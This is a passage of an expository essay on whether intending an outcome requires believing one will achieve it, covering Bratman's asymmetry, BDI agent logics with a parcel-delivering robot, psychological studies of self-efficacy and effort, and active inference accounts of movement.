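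In Bratman's example, someone intends to post her bills on the way to work, but she knows that she is forgetful and doesn't believe that she will do it. Bratman concluded that it is irrational to intend to do something while believing that one won't do it, but not necessarily irrational to intend it without believing that one will.

The requirement fits the purpose of planning. A plan to post the bills and a plan that assumes they won't get posted can't both work out. Mere doubt doesn't cause this trouble, and it can even help. The forgetful woman has a reason to leave the bills on top of her shoes, and she would have no such reason if she were sure of remembering. (With the bills on her shoes she may become sure, but she had the intention before that.)

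Richard Holton describes the state between belief and disbelief more fully. *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports that he thinks intending to do something requires at most a partial belief that one will do it. The woman treats both posting the bills and not posting them as live possibilities. Holton adds a matching idea of partial intention, for someone who follows two plans towards the same end. If her car won't start, she might ring a garage and also look up the bus times, without having settled on either way of getting to work.

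Harman and Velleman reply that the man making ten copies intends only to try to make them, and that he does believe he is trying. This fairly describes what he is sure of. But if the bottom three sheets come out blank, he has done everything he intended on this account, yet he will probably be annoyed and start again. The forgetful woman is an even harder case, because if she forgets the bills she won't even try to post them, so she can't be confident that she will try.

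The reply also leaves out what directs the trying. If the copier checks the bottom sheet and finds it faint, he increases the pressure until the sheet is legible. So he corrects his writing against the standard of ten legible copies. An attempt can't be the standard, since he was already making one when the sheet was faint. Even if philosophers agree to use "intend" only for the trying, they still need a name for the state that specifies ten legible copies, and the copier is in that state without believing he will succeed.

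Bratman faces this problem himself. He imagines someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand. Each game has a target, and the player knows the games are linked so that he can't hit both. It makes sense for him to aim at both and hope to hit one. If he hits the left target, he hits it intentionally. But if that means he intended to hit it, he must equally have intended to hit the right one, and together those intentions contradict his beliefs. Bratman therefore says the player intends only to try for each target, while a "guiding desire" steers him towards hitting it. Hugh McCann objected that this multiplies states that look like intentions. It does, but the guiding desire directs action towards a result without requiring a belief that the result will happen.

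Two other replies weaken the belief instead of the intention. The first is that "he is making ten copies" can be true even if he never finishes, just as "she was crossing the road" can be true of someone whom a car hit halfway. The copier may then know that he is making ten copies, but this is a belief about what is under way, so it isn't a belief in success. The second is Kieran Setiya's, quoted in Sinhababu (2013), *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*. It requires only that the person believe she is doing the thing or be more confident of it than she would otherwise be. The copier meets that condition if pressing hard raises his confidence from zero to 5 percent, so he can meet it while expecting to fail.

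On the other side, most people who buy a lottery ticket want to win, but few would say they intend to. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* discusses a lottery in connection with the idea that intending requires believing one will probably succeed. But low odds may not be the explanation. Someone who throws a basketball from the far end of the court also has poor odds, but she aims, and if the ball goes in, it is natural to say she meant it to. A ticket holder can't aim, because nothing she does after getting the ticket affects the draw, and that seems a sufficient reason not to say she intends to win.

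### Putting the belief condition into logic

Computer scientists took up Bratman's work because they wanted artificial agents that would stick to their plans, but not forever. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent keeps its beliefs, goals and intentions separate, so its designers have to decide how the three constrain one another.

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, did this in a logic of possible worlds, where each world is a complete timeline. An agent believes whatever is true in all the timelines it considers possible, and its goals are whatever is true in all the timelines it has chosen. Their main condition, which they call realism, is that the chosen timelines must be among the possible ones. It follows that

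$$\mathrm{BEL}(\varphi) \rightarrow \mathrm{GOAL}(\varphi)$$

In words, whatever the agent believes is also one of its goals. This counterintuitive rule gives something very close to Bratman's asymmetry. If the agent believes that a parcel will never arrive, it doesn't arrive in any possible timeline, including the chosen ones, so the agent can't have the parcel's arrival as a goal. If the agent is unsure, the parcel arrives in some possible timelines, and the agent can choose those.

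The drawback is that unwelcome facts become goals. Someone who goes to the dentist for a filling, and is certain that it will hurt, has pain in all her chosen timelines. Cohen and Levesque don't count this as an intention, because intentions must persist and she would drop the "goal" of pain if she learned that the filling wouldn't hurt. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) object that this fails for a patient who never stops believing that it will hurt.

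Rao and Georgeff replaced timelines with trees. Each tree has a single past and a branching future, with branches that include the agent's choices and the success or failure of its actions. They used several trees to represent what the agent doesn't know. The operator *optional* means that a statement holds on at least one branch of a tree, and *inevitable* means that it holds on all of them. The formula $\Diamond p$ means that $p$ is true at some point along a branch.

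Suppose a robot has to take a parcel to a flat on the fifth floor, and let $p$ mean that the parcel is at the flat. The robot can use a lift or a ramp. It knows that the ramp is clear but not whether the lift works, so it has two belief trees. In the first, both branches lead to the flat. In the second, only the ramp does, because the robot gets stuck in the lift.

To form a goal, the robot prunes the trees. It keeps both branches of the first tree and only the ramp in the second. In the pruned trees delivery is inevitable, so

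$$\mathrm{GOAL}(\text{inevitable } \Diamond p)$$

Strong realism, Rao and Georgeff's condition, requires every belief tree to contain a goal tree as a part of it. Their first axiom expresses this for any statement $\alpha$ about what is optional:

$$\mathrm{GOAL}(\alpha) \rightarrow \mathrm{BEL}(\alpha)$$

This and the robot's goal imply $\mathrm{BEL}(\text{optional } \Diamond p)$, which means the robot believes that it can deliver the parcel. It doesn't believe that delivery is inevitable, because one branch of the second tree ends in a stuck lift. It also doesn't have to believe that it will in fact deliver the parcel. The logic has formulas for what is possible and what is certain, but none for a plain forecast.

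An intention comes from pruning again. The robot discards the lift from the first tree too, and so commits itself to the ramp. A second axiom makes every intention a goal, $\mathrm{INTEND}(\alpha) \rightarrow \mathrm{GOAL}(\alpha)$, and a third connects intention with action. If $e$ is a single basic action, such as rolling forward onto the ramp, then

$$\mathrm{INTEND}(\mathrm{does}(e)) \rightarrow \mathrm{does}(e)$$

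The agent "does" $e$ whether the action succeeds or fails, so the axiom guarantees only an attempt. Another axiom ensures that the agent believes it has the intentions it has. Since the agent also believes the axioms themselves, a robot that intends to roll forward next must believe that it will attempt to. This is very close to what Harman and Velleman said about the copier. But the third axiom covers only basic actions that the robot is about to perform, so it doesn't require such confidence about the rest of the journey, or about bills to be posted tomorrow.

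### Where to put the doubt

Suppose the robot learns that someone may have locked a door at the top of the ramp. If its designer adds a third tree, in which the lift is broken and the door is locked, that tree has no branch with a delivery. The robot no longer believes that delivery is possible, so under strong realism it can't have delivery as a goal. But the designer could instead model the door as one that might not open when the robot pushes it. Then every tree has a branch on which the door opens, and the robot may keep its goal, however unlikely that branch is.

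The copier raises the same problem. Strong realism rules out his goal if his doubt is about whether the paper is too thick, but permits it if his doubt is about whether his hand will press evenly enough. Ordinary judgements about intention don't seem to depend on this difference, and the copier might not know which kind of doubt he has.

In a companion paper, *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, Rao and Georgeff concede that strong realism captures only a weak form of Bratman's asymmetry, although it solves all the side-effect problems. Cohen and Levesque's realism captures more of the asymmetry but doesn't solve all of those problems. They look for conditions that combine the merits of both. The loosest of the three conditions, weak realism, requires only that the agent consider at least one of its chosen worlds possible.

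| Condition | Axiom | Can the robot pursue delivery if it isn't sure that delivery is possible? | Does a certain side effect become a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong realism | $\mathrm{GOAL}(\alpha) \rightarrow \mathrm{BEL}(\alpha)$ | no | no |
| Realism | $\mathrm{BEL}(\varphi) \rightarrow \mathrm{GOAL}(\varphi)$ | yes | yes |
| Weak realism | $\mathrm{GOAL}(\varphi) \rightarrow \neg\mathrm{BEL}(\neg\varphi)$ | yes | no |

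Weak realism is closest to Bratman's view, since it excludes only goals the agent believes it cannot achieve. None of the three conditions requires the agent to believe it will succeed.

These logics also treat belief and intention as all or nothing. Suppose a robot has thirty parcels and a 97 percent chance of delivering each one. If 97 percent is enough for belief, the robot believes of each parcel that it will deliver it. The logic then requires it to believe that it will deliver all thirty, although the chance of that is only about 40 percent. Likewise, if it intends to deliver each parcel, it must intend to deliver all thirty. Goldstein's *A Preface Paradox for Intention* uses a similar problem to argue that people who intend several things needn't intend all of them together. Goldstein proposes that intentions come in degrees that obey the laws of probability. That would suit a robot,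 since it has to handle probabilities anyway.

### When to give up

A goal that the agent drops at the first setback is of little use. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, a "fanatically" committed agent keeps its goal until it believes the goal is achieved or that it can't achieve it. An agent with a "relativized" commitment may also drop the goal under other specified conditions, such as a customer cancelling an order.

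Rao and Georgeff wrote similar policies as axioms about how intentions change. In each, the robot goes on intending delivery until some condition holds.

| Commitment | The robot keeps its intention until |
|---|---|
| Blind | $\mathrm{BEL}(p)$ |
| Single-minded | $\mathrm{BEL}(p) \vee \neg\mathrm{BEL}(\text{optional } \Diamond p)$ |
| Open-minded | $\mathrm{BEL}(p) \vee \neg\mathrm{GOAL}(\text{optional } \Diamond p)$ |

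The blind robot stops only when it believes the parcel is at the flat. The single-minded robot also stops if it no longer believes delivery is possible, and the open-minded robot if it no longer has delivery as a goal.

If builders brick up the entrance to the flat while the robot is on its way, a single-minded robot sees the wall, stops believing that delivery is possible, and drops the intention, whereas a blind robot has to keep it. But another axiom, meant to prevent endless procrastination, requires an agent to give up every intention eventually. Rao and Georgeff prove from these two requirements that a blindly committed agent inevitably comes to believe it has succeeded. The blind robot facing the wall could therefore satisfy the axioms only by falsely believing that it had made the delivery.

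Strong realism makes this worse because every intention requires a belief that success is possible. The blind robot must therefore keep believing that there is a way into the flat for as long as it keeps its intention. This is the wishful thinking that Grice worried about, except that here the axioms require it. The sensible remedy is the single-minded policy, under which the robot keeps its intention only as long as it believes success is possible.

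Rao and Georgeff also show that if all the robot's beliefs are true, including those about the future, the blind robot delivers the parcel. They admit that theorems like this are less useful than one would like, because the proof holds whether or not the robot does anything. If the flat is bricked up, the theorem implies only that no robot with true beliefs could satisfy the axioms.

Believing in success can also make an agent give up a goal too early. Suppose a designer, to save effort, makes the robot drop any goal it expects to be achieved. The robot plans to use the ramp, predicts that the parcel will reach the flat, and drops the delivery as unnecessary. Researchers call this the "Little Nell" problem, after a heroine whose rescuer works out that his plan will save her, concludes that she is no longer in danger, and abandons the plan. Rao and Georgeff's robot avoids the problem because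 it stops when it believes the parcel *is* at the flat, rather than when it expects the parcel to get there. Its belief in success is also conditional, since it believes only that the parcel will be delivered if it carries out its intentions.

### From a wish to a pursued goal

These axioms govern goals an agent already has. In *The role of beliefs in goal dynamics*, Castelfranchi and Paglieri (2007) asked how a desire becomes an intention and found that different beliefs are involved at different stages.

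Motivating beliefs activate a goal. Learning that her parcel is in the lobby makes the woman in the flat want it now. Assessment beliefs can then stop the goal from going further. She won't pursue the parcel if she believes that she already has it, that it will reach her without her doing anything, or that she can't possibly get it. If she has none of these beliefs, she could still pursue the goal. Beliefs about costs and conflicts then affect whether she chooses it over her other goals. Finally, she needs beliefs about the means and her own ability before she can turn her choice into an intention she can carry out.

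The assessment beliefs work as vetoes, so she can pursue the parcel without being convinced that she will get it, as long as she isn't convinced that she can't. This agrees with Bratman's asymmetry, but a confident forecast of the desired outcome can also end the pursuit, which Bratman didn't emphasise. Such a forecast justifies stopping only if the outcome doesn't depend on her. She can stay on the sofa if she expects the robot to bring the parcel, but she has to get up if she expects to have it because she is going to fetch it. A forecast that the parcel will be here doesn't distinguish these cases, which is also why the rescuer in the Little Nell problem fails.

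Castelfranchi's later *Intentions in the Light of Goals* divides an intention into two layers, the action to carry out and the outcome that motivates it, each of which can fail separately. The copier may get cramp and stop pressing, or he may press as hard as he meant to and still find the bottom sheet blank. He can be confident about the action and doubtful about the outcome. This seems to describe him better than saying he intends only to try, because the ten copies remain part of what he intends.

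### What a reference signal adds

To keep straight on the ramp, the robot needs only a small feedback loop that steers its wheels towards a reference heading. Like the thermostat, this loop corrects errors without any belief about success.

This doesn't show that intentions can do without such beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in the fuller kind of action an agent commonly adopts her goal after weighing her options and opportunities, and she is aware of what she is doing and what it is for. The wheel loop doesn't weigh options or choose between the lift and the ramp, and nobody could use its reference heading to decide whether to promise the customer a parcel by noon.

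A dispatcher deciding whether to make that promise needs to estimate the robot's chance of arriving by noon, but she can send the robot even if the chance is low. If it is 95 percent, she can make the promise. If it is 5 percent, she can still send the robot and ask a colleague to carry a second parcel up the stairs. The robot may have the same goal in both cases. Planning therefore supports a weaker condition than the intention-belief principle. Someone who plans around a goal needs some idea of her chances, and she shouldn't rely on success more than they justify.

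The two kinds of design differ most when failure is certain. Suppose the robot has to move twenty boxes before the building closes, and calculates that it has time for only twelve. A single-minded BDI robot whose sole intention is to move all twenty should drop that intention, and then it has no reason to move any. A controller with a reference of twenty boxes upstairs would keep carrying until closing time and move twelve, much as the heater keeps running with the window open. The designer of the BDI robot can get the same result by adding a goal of moving as many boxes as possible, if she thinks of it beforehand. A person usually makes this change herself, giving up on moving all twenty as soon as she sees that there isn't time, but continuing to move boxes.

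## Whether expecting success raises effort: the psychological experiments

Someone who has time to move only twelve of twenty boxes before closing might carry them faster if she thought she could move them all. Philosophers ask whether a person can intend to do something without believing that she will do it. Psychologists have tested whether that belief makes people work harder, and they have disagreed about the results for more than twenty years.

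### Confidence, error and giving up

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term self-efficacy for a person's belief that she can succeed at a task. In his 1977 theory, people with more self-efficacy set themselves harder goals, put in more effort and persist longer, so they perform better.

In a control loop, effort depends on the error the system perceives. Someone who overestimates her progress perceives too little error and eases off too soon. Powers predicted in 1991 that confidence could lower performance in this way.

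Suppose a student wants a grade of 80. She would get 60 if she took the exam today, and each hour of study adds 4 points. If she believes that she would get $\hat{p}$ today and would gain $\hat{g}$ points an hour, the number of hours she plans to study is

$$h = \frac{80-\hat{p}}{\hat{g}}$$

With accurate beliefs, she studies for five hours and gets 80. If she thinks she would already get 68, she studies for three hours and gets 72, though a practice test after the three hours would show her the mistake. She studies less in the second case because she overestimates her present level. She expects to get 80 in both cases, so a psychologist who asked only what grade she expected would miss the difference.

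Charles Carver and Michael Scheier combined error with expectancy. In their model, error drives effort, as it does for Powers, but when people run into difficulty they stop to consider whether they can still succeed. They go back to work if they think they can, but if they are doubtful enough, they withdraw effort and, where they can, abandon the goal. They also proposed a second loop that monitors how fast the error is shrinking. Progress faster than necessary feels good, and Carver and Scheier expect people to respond by coasting.

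They tested the first part in 1979 with Paul Blaney. After participants failed at one task, the experimenters led them to expect to do well or badly on another. Some worked in front of a mirror, which was meant to make them pay more attention to the gap between their performance and their standard. The mirror made the hopeful participants persist longer and the pessimistic ones give up sooner. A simple control loop would predict only the first result, because attending to the error should make everyone try harder.

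### Playing Mastermind

In the code-breaking game Mastermind, a player tries to discover a hidden pattern of colours, using the feedback on each guess to choose the next. For *The changing signs in the relationships among self-efficacy, personal goals, and performance* (2001), Vancouver, Thompson and Williams had 56 undergraduates play the game repeatedly. They compared each player's games with one another rather than comparing different players. Doing well raised players' confidence, but higher confidence predicted worse performance in the next game.

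Players who were more confident on average also played better on average, with a correlation of 0.54. This can be true even though players did worse when they felt more confident than usual. Suppose a strong player usually needs five guesses and a weak one eight, and each needs an extra guess when she feels unusually confident. The strong player is still more confident and more successful on average than the weak one.

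Confidence might also have varied with something else that affected the games, so Vancouver, Thompson and colleagues (2002), in *Two studies examining the negative effect of self-efficacy on performance*, raised it experimentally in 43 of 87 undergraduates. LearnLab's *Overconfidence in Self-Efficacy* describes a method used with Mastermind, in which the early puzzles are set to match the players' guesses. The 43 students whose confidence was raised did worse on the next trial. In a second study, with 104 undergraduates, confident players made more logical errors.

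Vancouver, in *Response to Bandura*, explains this with a control loop inside the larger one. To break the code, a player needs to think through the feedback from earlier guesses and have some sense of whether she has thought enough. Confidence seems to make her feel she has thought enough when she hasn't. Vancouver concedes his team couldn't measure this feeling directly and had to rely on the logical errors it should produce. He doesn't think asking players about it would have helped much, because control loops often work without awareness.

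In the 2001 experiment, players who reported higher goals did worse in the next game, which contradicts both control theory and Bandura's theory. Vancouver suspected that the players didn't want to look silly by naming a goal far above their recent scores, so they reported something closer to a forecast. A second study, with 185 undergraduates, used assigned goals. Players with harder assigned goals did better, but the goals they reported were still negatively related to performance. If Vancouver is right, even asking people directly about their goals can measure their predictions instead.

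### Bandura's objections

In *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited*, Bandura and Locke (2003) replied that nine meta-analyses and a large literature on goal setting contradicted these findings. Positive correlations between confidence and success are common. In sport, for example, Cinks and Austers (2021) cite a meta-analysis of 45 studies that found a correlation of 0.38. But correlations across people can't show that confidence causes success, because skilled people have good reason to be confident.

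When researchers statistically control for past performance to try to remove the effect of skill, the relationship between confidence and later performance usually becomes negligible. Bandura objects that confidence helped produce the past performance, so controlling for it removes part of the effect they are looking for. Vancouver accepts that this could be right, so he prefers to follow the same person over many trials.

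Bandura and Locke also objected to the control loop itself. They argued that people not only reduce discrepancies but also create them by adopting challenging goals. A runner who finishes ten kilometres in an hour may decide to aim for 55 minutes, although a system that only removed error could have stopped there. Powers's hierarchy can account for this, because a higher loop, such as one for feeling that she is improving, can create error in a lower one, as when the driver reached for the mirror. But the objection still applies at the top of the hierarchy, where Powers said little about why people have the goals they have.

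By 2012 Bandura had listed twenty methodological faults in the studies by Vancouver's group. Vancouver dismisses fifteen as false or mostly false and the other five as true but trivial. One complaint was that Mastermind is a guessing game with no continuity from one puzzle to the next. But players can use the same method on each random puzzle, and the differences between players show that skill matters. Bandura's better point is that such disconnected tasks give players nothing to learn step by step, so confidence can't help them improve. Vancouver thinks players can learn the games, though the sessions were too short for much learning to show. He also calls the complaint a red herring, because confidence can have other effects when nobody is learning. That defends his experiments, but they still don't show whether a teacher should encourage a beginner.

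Vancouver and Kendall's 2006 study is closer to ordinary life. Students estimated the grade they would get if they took an exam immediately, generally two days before the real one. They weren't asked to predict their actual grade because that prediction would have included the benefit of the studying still to come. When students gave higher estimates, they planned to study less. The evidence that they also performed worse was very weak, with a p-value of 0.046 that became 0.051 when Vancouver repeated the analysis with newer software. Vancouver says he never expected an effect on performance in this study, because students would have to misjudge their level badly and then rely on that judgement.

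### How large is the negative effect?

Other studies that followed people over time have had mixed results. *An examination of the dynamic relationship between self-efficacy and performance* (Yeo and Neal, 2006) reports the negative relationship in people practising an air traffic control task. *Revisiting the Within-Person Self-Efficacy and Performance Relation* (Richard, Diefendorff and Martin, 2006) covers classroom exams and a computerised learning task. In both settings, good performance raised later confidence, but confidence didn't have the positive relationship with later performance that Bandura predicts.

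In *Exploring the possible negative effects of self-efficacy upon performance*, a thesis from Bangor University, each participant made 800 golf putts, compared with eight to ten trials in some earlier work. Confidence had a positive effect in only one of the four sessions, and that effect was weak.

Sitzmann and Yeo (2013), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Within-Person Self-Efficacy Domain*, pooled studies of this kind. The average correlation between a person's confidence and her performance was 0.23, in the direction Bandura predicted. It fell to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant once Sitzmann and Yeo allowed for a steady trend over time. People tend to become better and more confident with practice, so the two could rise together without either affecting the other.

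An average near zero is evidence against the idea that confidence generally raises performance. It doesn't support a general negative effect either, and Vancouver describes the negative effect on performance as weak. However, an average can be near zero because confidence raises effort in some situations and lowers it in others.

### Deciding to start and deciding how hard to try

Vancouver, More and Yoder (2008), in *Self-efficacy and resource allocation*, separated the decision to attempt a task from the decision about how much time to spend on it. The earlier experiments had mixed the two together. Participants had three minutes to "nail" as many boards as possible by clicking on squares that moved randomly around a screen. Before each board appeared, they learned its size and chose how long to spend on it, from zero to ten seconds. They often skipped the smallest boards, which they were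 least confident of hitting. Among the boards they attempted, they gave more time to the smaller ones.

Olenick (2017), in *Adapting for Success*, describes the resulting model as discontinuous. People don't try when their confidence is low. They start trying, and try hardest, at moderate confidence, and their effort then falls as their confidence rises further.

The student example shows how this pattern could arise. Suppose she is willing to study for at most six hours, and won't study at all if she thinks reaching 80 would take longer. She knows she would score 60 today, and her true rate of improvement is still 4 points an hour.

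| Gain she expects per hour | Hours she thinks she needs | Hours she studies | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| 4 points | 5 | 5 | 80 |
| 5 points | 4 | 4 | 76 |
| 10 points | 2 | 2 | 68 |

Encouragement helps the student if she expects to gain 2 points an hour, because it gets her to start. It harms her if it raises her expectation from 4 points an hour to 10. According to an Ohio University summary of Vancouver's research, putting less effort into an easier task is efficient if the person has judged the task correctly. If the student really did gain 10 points an hour, two hours would be enough.

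The board experiment can't fully separate confidence from task difficulty, because smaller boards take longer to hit. Beck and Schmidt (2015), in *Negative Relationships Between Self-Efficacy and Performance Can Be Adaptive*, instead measured how students' confidence varied during a maths test while keeping the average difficulty the same. Seventy students completed 42 problems in six blocks of seven. Before each block, they rated how confident they were of reaching each possible score. Some had seven minutes per block and others had no time limit.

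When a student's average confidence rose by ten percentage points, she spent about 5 seconds less on each problem if time was short and about 12 seconds more if it was unlimited. A control loop with a fixed goal and an accurate sensor doesn't explain the increase. Beck and Schmidt suggest that confident people commit to harder goals when extra effort requires little sacrifice. In control terms, confidence would then raise the reference as well as lower the estimate of the work needed to reach it.

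Students had limited time and did best when they spent a moderate amount of it on each problem. Beck and Schmidt estimate that going from low to moderate confidence cut the time per problem from 56 to 43 seconds, which left more time for other problems and raised the score from about 59 to 64 percent. Going from moderate to high confidence cut the time to 29 seconds, and the score fell back to 59 percent. These estimates include only the effect that confidence had on scores by changing the time spent per problem. Confidence had no detectable direct relationship with scores, which again shows that effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall correlation.

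Vancouver and Purl (2017), in *Computational Model of Self-Efficacy's Various Effects on Performance*, formalized the explanation of these positive and negative effects. Building such a model requires specifying where a belief enters the loop, which the word "confidence" doesn't do, since it can refer to a person's present level, her rate of improvement or her chance of success. *Unpacking the Nonlinear Effect of Self-Efficacy in Entrepreneurship* looked for nonlinear effects outside the laboratory, following 84 founders in a Philippine business accelerator through six rounds of questions. It considered their effort and feedback-seeking as possible explanations for why more confidence isn't always better.

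### Expecting success and fantasising about it

A student may expect to pass an exam without spending much time imagining it, or enjoy imagining in detail that she passes even though she expects to fail. Oettingen and Mayer (2002), in *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, measured expectations and fantasies separately. They defined a positive expectation as judging a desired future to be likely, and a positive fantasy as enjoying one's thoughts and images of that future.

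The participants were graduates looking for work, students with a crush on someone, students facing an exam, and patients about to have a hip replaced. Weeks or months later, or up to two years later for some, people with more positive expectations had generally tried harder and done better. People with more positive fantasies had done worse. For example, graduates who enjoyed fantasising about their careers had sent out fewer applications and received fewer job offers.

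Ability could explain the finding about expectations, as it could Bandura's correlations. Graduates with good qualifications have reason to expect job offers and are more likely to get them. The finding about fantasies is harder to explain through ability, but people who already put in little effort might also daydream more.

Kappes and Oettingen (2011), in *Positive Fantasies about Idealized Futures Sap Energy*, therefore told people what to imagine. In one of their four experiments, women imagined either looking good in fashionable high-heeled shoes or a less flattering version of the same future. The positive fantasy led to lower systolic blood pressure, which Kappes and Oettingen used as a sign of how much energy the body was mobilising. Other experiments compared positive fantasies with negative and neutral ones. Without the neutral comparison, the results might only show that worrying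 raises energy. In the last experiment, changes in energy helped to explain how much people accomplished in the following week.

Kappes and Oettingen argue that a positive fantasy lets people enjoy the desired future in their minds, so they don't generate the energy to pursue it. This resembles Powers's imagination mode, where the higher loop receives a signal that matches its reference and its error disappears. But their explanation concerns energy, not comparators and reference signals, so the connection to Powers is an interpretation of their results. Positive fantasies also lowered energy more when they concerned a more pressing need, which fits this interpretation particularly well. If effort is proportional to error, removing a large error should reduce effort more than removing a small one.

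The timing fits less well, because in imagination mode the error should disappear only while the person is imagining. When the driver stops picturing her hand on the mirror, she feels it on the steering wheel again and the full error returns. Imagination mode alone therefore doesn't explain why an enjoyable fantasy would affect the following week, or a career two years later. Frequent daydreaming could take up time that people would otherwise use to act. Or some of the imagined success might stay mixed with later perceptions, as Powers's early papers allow, so that people feel closer to the goal than they are. Measuring blood pressure can't distinguish these possibilities, and pleasant thoughts might lower it simply because they are relaxing. A better test would be to ask people, some time after a fantasy, how close they are to the goal, and compare their answers with their real progress.

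### Imagining the obstacle too

In Oettingen's remedy, mental contrasting, a student first imagines passing the exam and then imagines what stands in the way, such as evenings with friends. Oettingen, Pak and Schnetter (2001), in *Self-Regulation of Goal Setting*, found that this made people more committed if they thought they were likely to succeed and less committed if they thought they were unlikely to. People who only fantasised, or only thought about the obstacles, had a moderate level of commitment that depended little on their expectations.

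These results support Carver and Scheier's combination better than either of the simpler theories. Like the mirror, the exercise draws attention to a gap, and how people respond depends on whether they think they can close it.

The order of the two steps in the exercise matters. When people thought about the obstacle first and the desired future second, their commitment no longer followed their expectations. A comparator that took the imagined success as its reference and the obstacle as the present state would compute the same difference in either order, so it wouldn't account for this result. Oettingen's explanation is that imagining success first makes people see the present circumstance as an obstacle to it. This may be right, but simple subtraction doesn't provide that interpretation of the situation.

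Practical programmes often combine mental contrasting with a specific plan, such as "if my friends call, I'll say that I'm free on Saturday". Wang, Wang and Gai (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions on Goal Attainment*, found that the combination had an average benefit of about a third of a standard deviation. That is a useful benefit for a short exercise, but the result doesn't show how much of it comes from the contrast rather than the plan.

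### When people stop trying

Experiments are better evidence about starting and working on a goal than about giving one up. Someone who skips a board in the clicking game loses almost nothing, because another soon appears, whereas someone who abandons a medical degree loses years of work and perhaps her sense of who she is. No experimenter can randomly assign people to believe for five years that they will become doctors. Most participants are also pursuing a goal that someone else gave them an hour earlier.

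Eight students dropped out of Beck and Schmidt's study partway through, seven of them from the group with unlimited time. They had spent longer on each problem and done worse than the students who finished, but their confidence wasn't detectably lower. Eight people are too few to show that confidence was irrelevant. Still, people can quit because a task is taking too long, whatever they think of their ability.

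Low effort is also ambiguous. A student who isn't studying may think she is nearly ready, or she may have decided she can't pass. A low score on a practice test should help distinguish the two. If she was overconfident, she will learn that she is less prepared than she thought and will probably study more. If she had already begun to give up, the score gives her another reason to stop.

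## Active inference: the goal as a predicted sensation

Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed between 2009 and 2013, uses one quantity for both a goal and an expectation. Psychologists who study effort treat a student's goal and her expectation as two quantities, though their questionnaires sometimes mix them up. According to Friston and his colleagues, the brain sends predictions of bodily sensations instead of muscle commands, and reflexes make the predictions come true.

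### Predictions in place of commands

Someone reaching for a cup needs her muscles to pull with the right force at the right time. On one influential view, her brain uses an inverse model to work backwards from the result she wants to the muscle commands that would produce it. Parr, Ramstead and Friston (2025), in *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, explain that active inference needs only a forward model, which predicts sensations. The brain predicts how the arm would feel as it moved to the cup, and the spinal cord turns that prediction into muscle commands. As in ideomotor theory, the idea of the movement's effects produces the movement.

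A reflex in the spinal cord adjusts a muscle to match the brain's prediction. Sensors in the muscle signal its length and how fast the length is changing. This signal and the brain's prediction reach the same cells in the spinal cord. One excites the cells and the other inhibits them, so the two cancel if they match. If they don't, motor neurons change how hard the muscle contracts. This changes the muscle's length, and therefore the signal, until the signal matches the prediction. A doctor's tap on the tendon below the kneecap triggers the same reflex. The tap stretches the muscle slightly, the signal no longer matches the prediction, and the leg kicks.

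Parr and colleagues treat the equivalence of "the preferred state (set point) and the predicted state" as central to the theory. They add that a prediction in this sense is whatever the brain's model implies about the sensory signals arriving now, and needn't be about the future. So the woman's brain is predicting, for the present moment, sensations that she isn't having yet, rather than forecasting that her hand will get to the cup.

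Active inference keeps no separate record of what the agent values. Engineers usually write a cost function, which specifies how bad each outcome would be, and look for actions that keep it low. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* (2012) shows how prior beliefs can replace the cost function, so that a bad outcome is one that the agent believes is unlikely to happen to it.

The strength of a reflex depends on precision, the inverse of variance, which measures how much confidence the brain gives to a signal or belief. Parr and colleagues treat precision as the gain of the reflex and use it to interpret neurological symptoms. Damage to the pathways from the cortex to the spinal cord makes reflexes too brisk, which suggests that these pathways normally hold the gain down. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow took the swinging hands of patients with damage to the cerebellum as evidence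 of feedback. Parr and colleagues explain the swings with simulations, in which a nervous system that overestimates how smoothly its sensory signals vary produces similar movements.

### Feldman's equilibrium point

The idea of moving a limb by resetting a reflex is older than active inference. According to the equilibrium-point hypothesis, which the physiologist Anatol Feldman developed, the brain helps to set a threshold length for each muscle. The muscle pulls only when it is longer than its threshold. If $x$ is the length, $\lambda$ the threshold and $k$ the stiffness, the force is

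$$f = k \max(x-\lambda,\,0)$$

Suppose a muscle in the upper arm is 20 cm long and its threshold is also 20 cm, so it isn't pulling. If the brain lowers the threshold to 18 cm, the muscle is 2 cm longer than its threshold, so it pulls and shortens until it reaches 18 cm and the force disappears. If the person is holding something that requires 5 newtons of force from this muscle, and the muscle's stiffness is 10 newtons per centimetre, it stops at 18.5 cm instead. A proportional controller leaves the same kind of shortfall when it heats a room.

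The brain has moved the arm without calculating a force, which appealed to Friston and his colleagues. But a threshold of 18 cm is not obviously a prediction. It is the length at which motor neurons start to respond, and a muscle that stays at 18.5 cm doesn't make it false. Parr and colleagues recover Feldman's equation from active inference by adding the assumptions that the predicted velocity always leads towards a resting point and that the sensory signal reveals the muscle's state precisely. This shows that the two accounts can produce the same force, but not that the threshold represents an expected length, because the force would be the same if the threshold represented nothing.

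Many people have stiff, overactive muscles after a stroke. Parr and colleagues attribute them to excessive gain, while equilibrium-point researchers think the threshold has become too low. In the equation, a higher gain makes the muscle resist more strongly for each centimetre of stretch, and a lower threshold makes it begin to resist at a shorter length. A clinician could measure both, but neither result would show whether the reference is a prediction, because an ordinary control loop also has a gain and a reference.

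### A room with one belief

The heated room shows what happens when a goal enters the estimate of the present. Let $s$ be the thermometer reading, $g$ the goal and $m$ the system's belief about the temperature. Friston's proposal is that perception and action both reduce a quantity called free energy. With one variable, bell-shaped uncertainty and fixed precisions, it is, apart from constants,

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\pi_s (s-m)^2 + \pi_g (m-g)^2\right]$$

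where $\pi_s$ is the precision of the thermometer and $\pi_g$ the precision of the goal, which has the role of a prior belief. The first term grows when the belief disagrees with the thermometer, and the second when it disagrees with the goal. Perception reduces $F$ by changing $m$. The best value is where the slope is zero:

$$-\pi_s(s-m) + \pi_g(m-g) = 0, \qquad m = \frac{\pi_s s + \pi_g g}{\pi_s+\pi_g}$$

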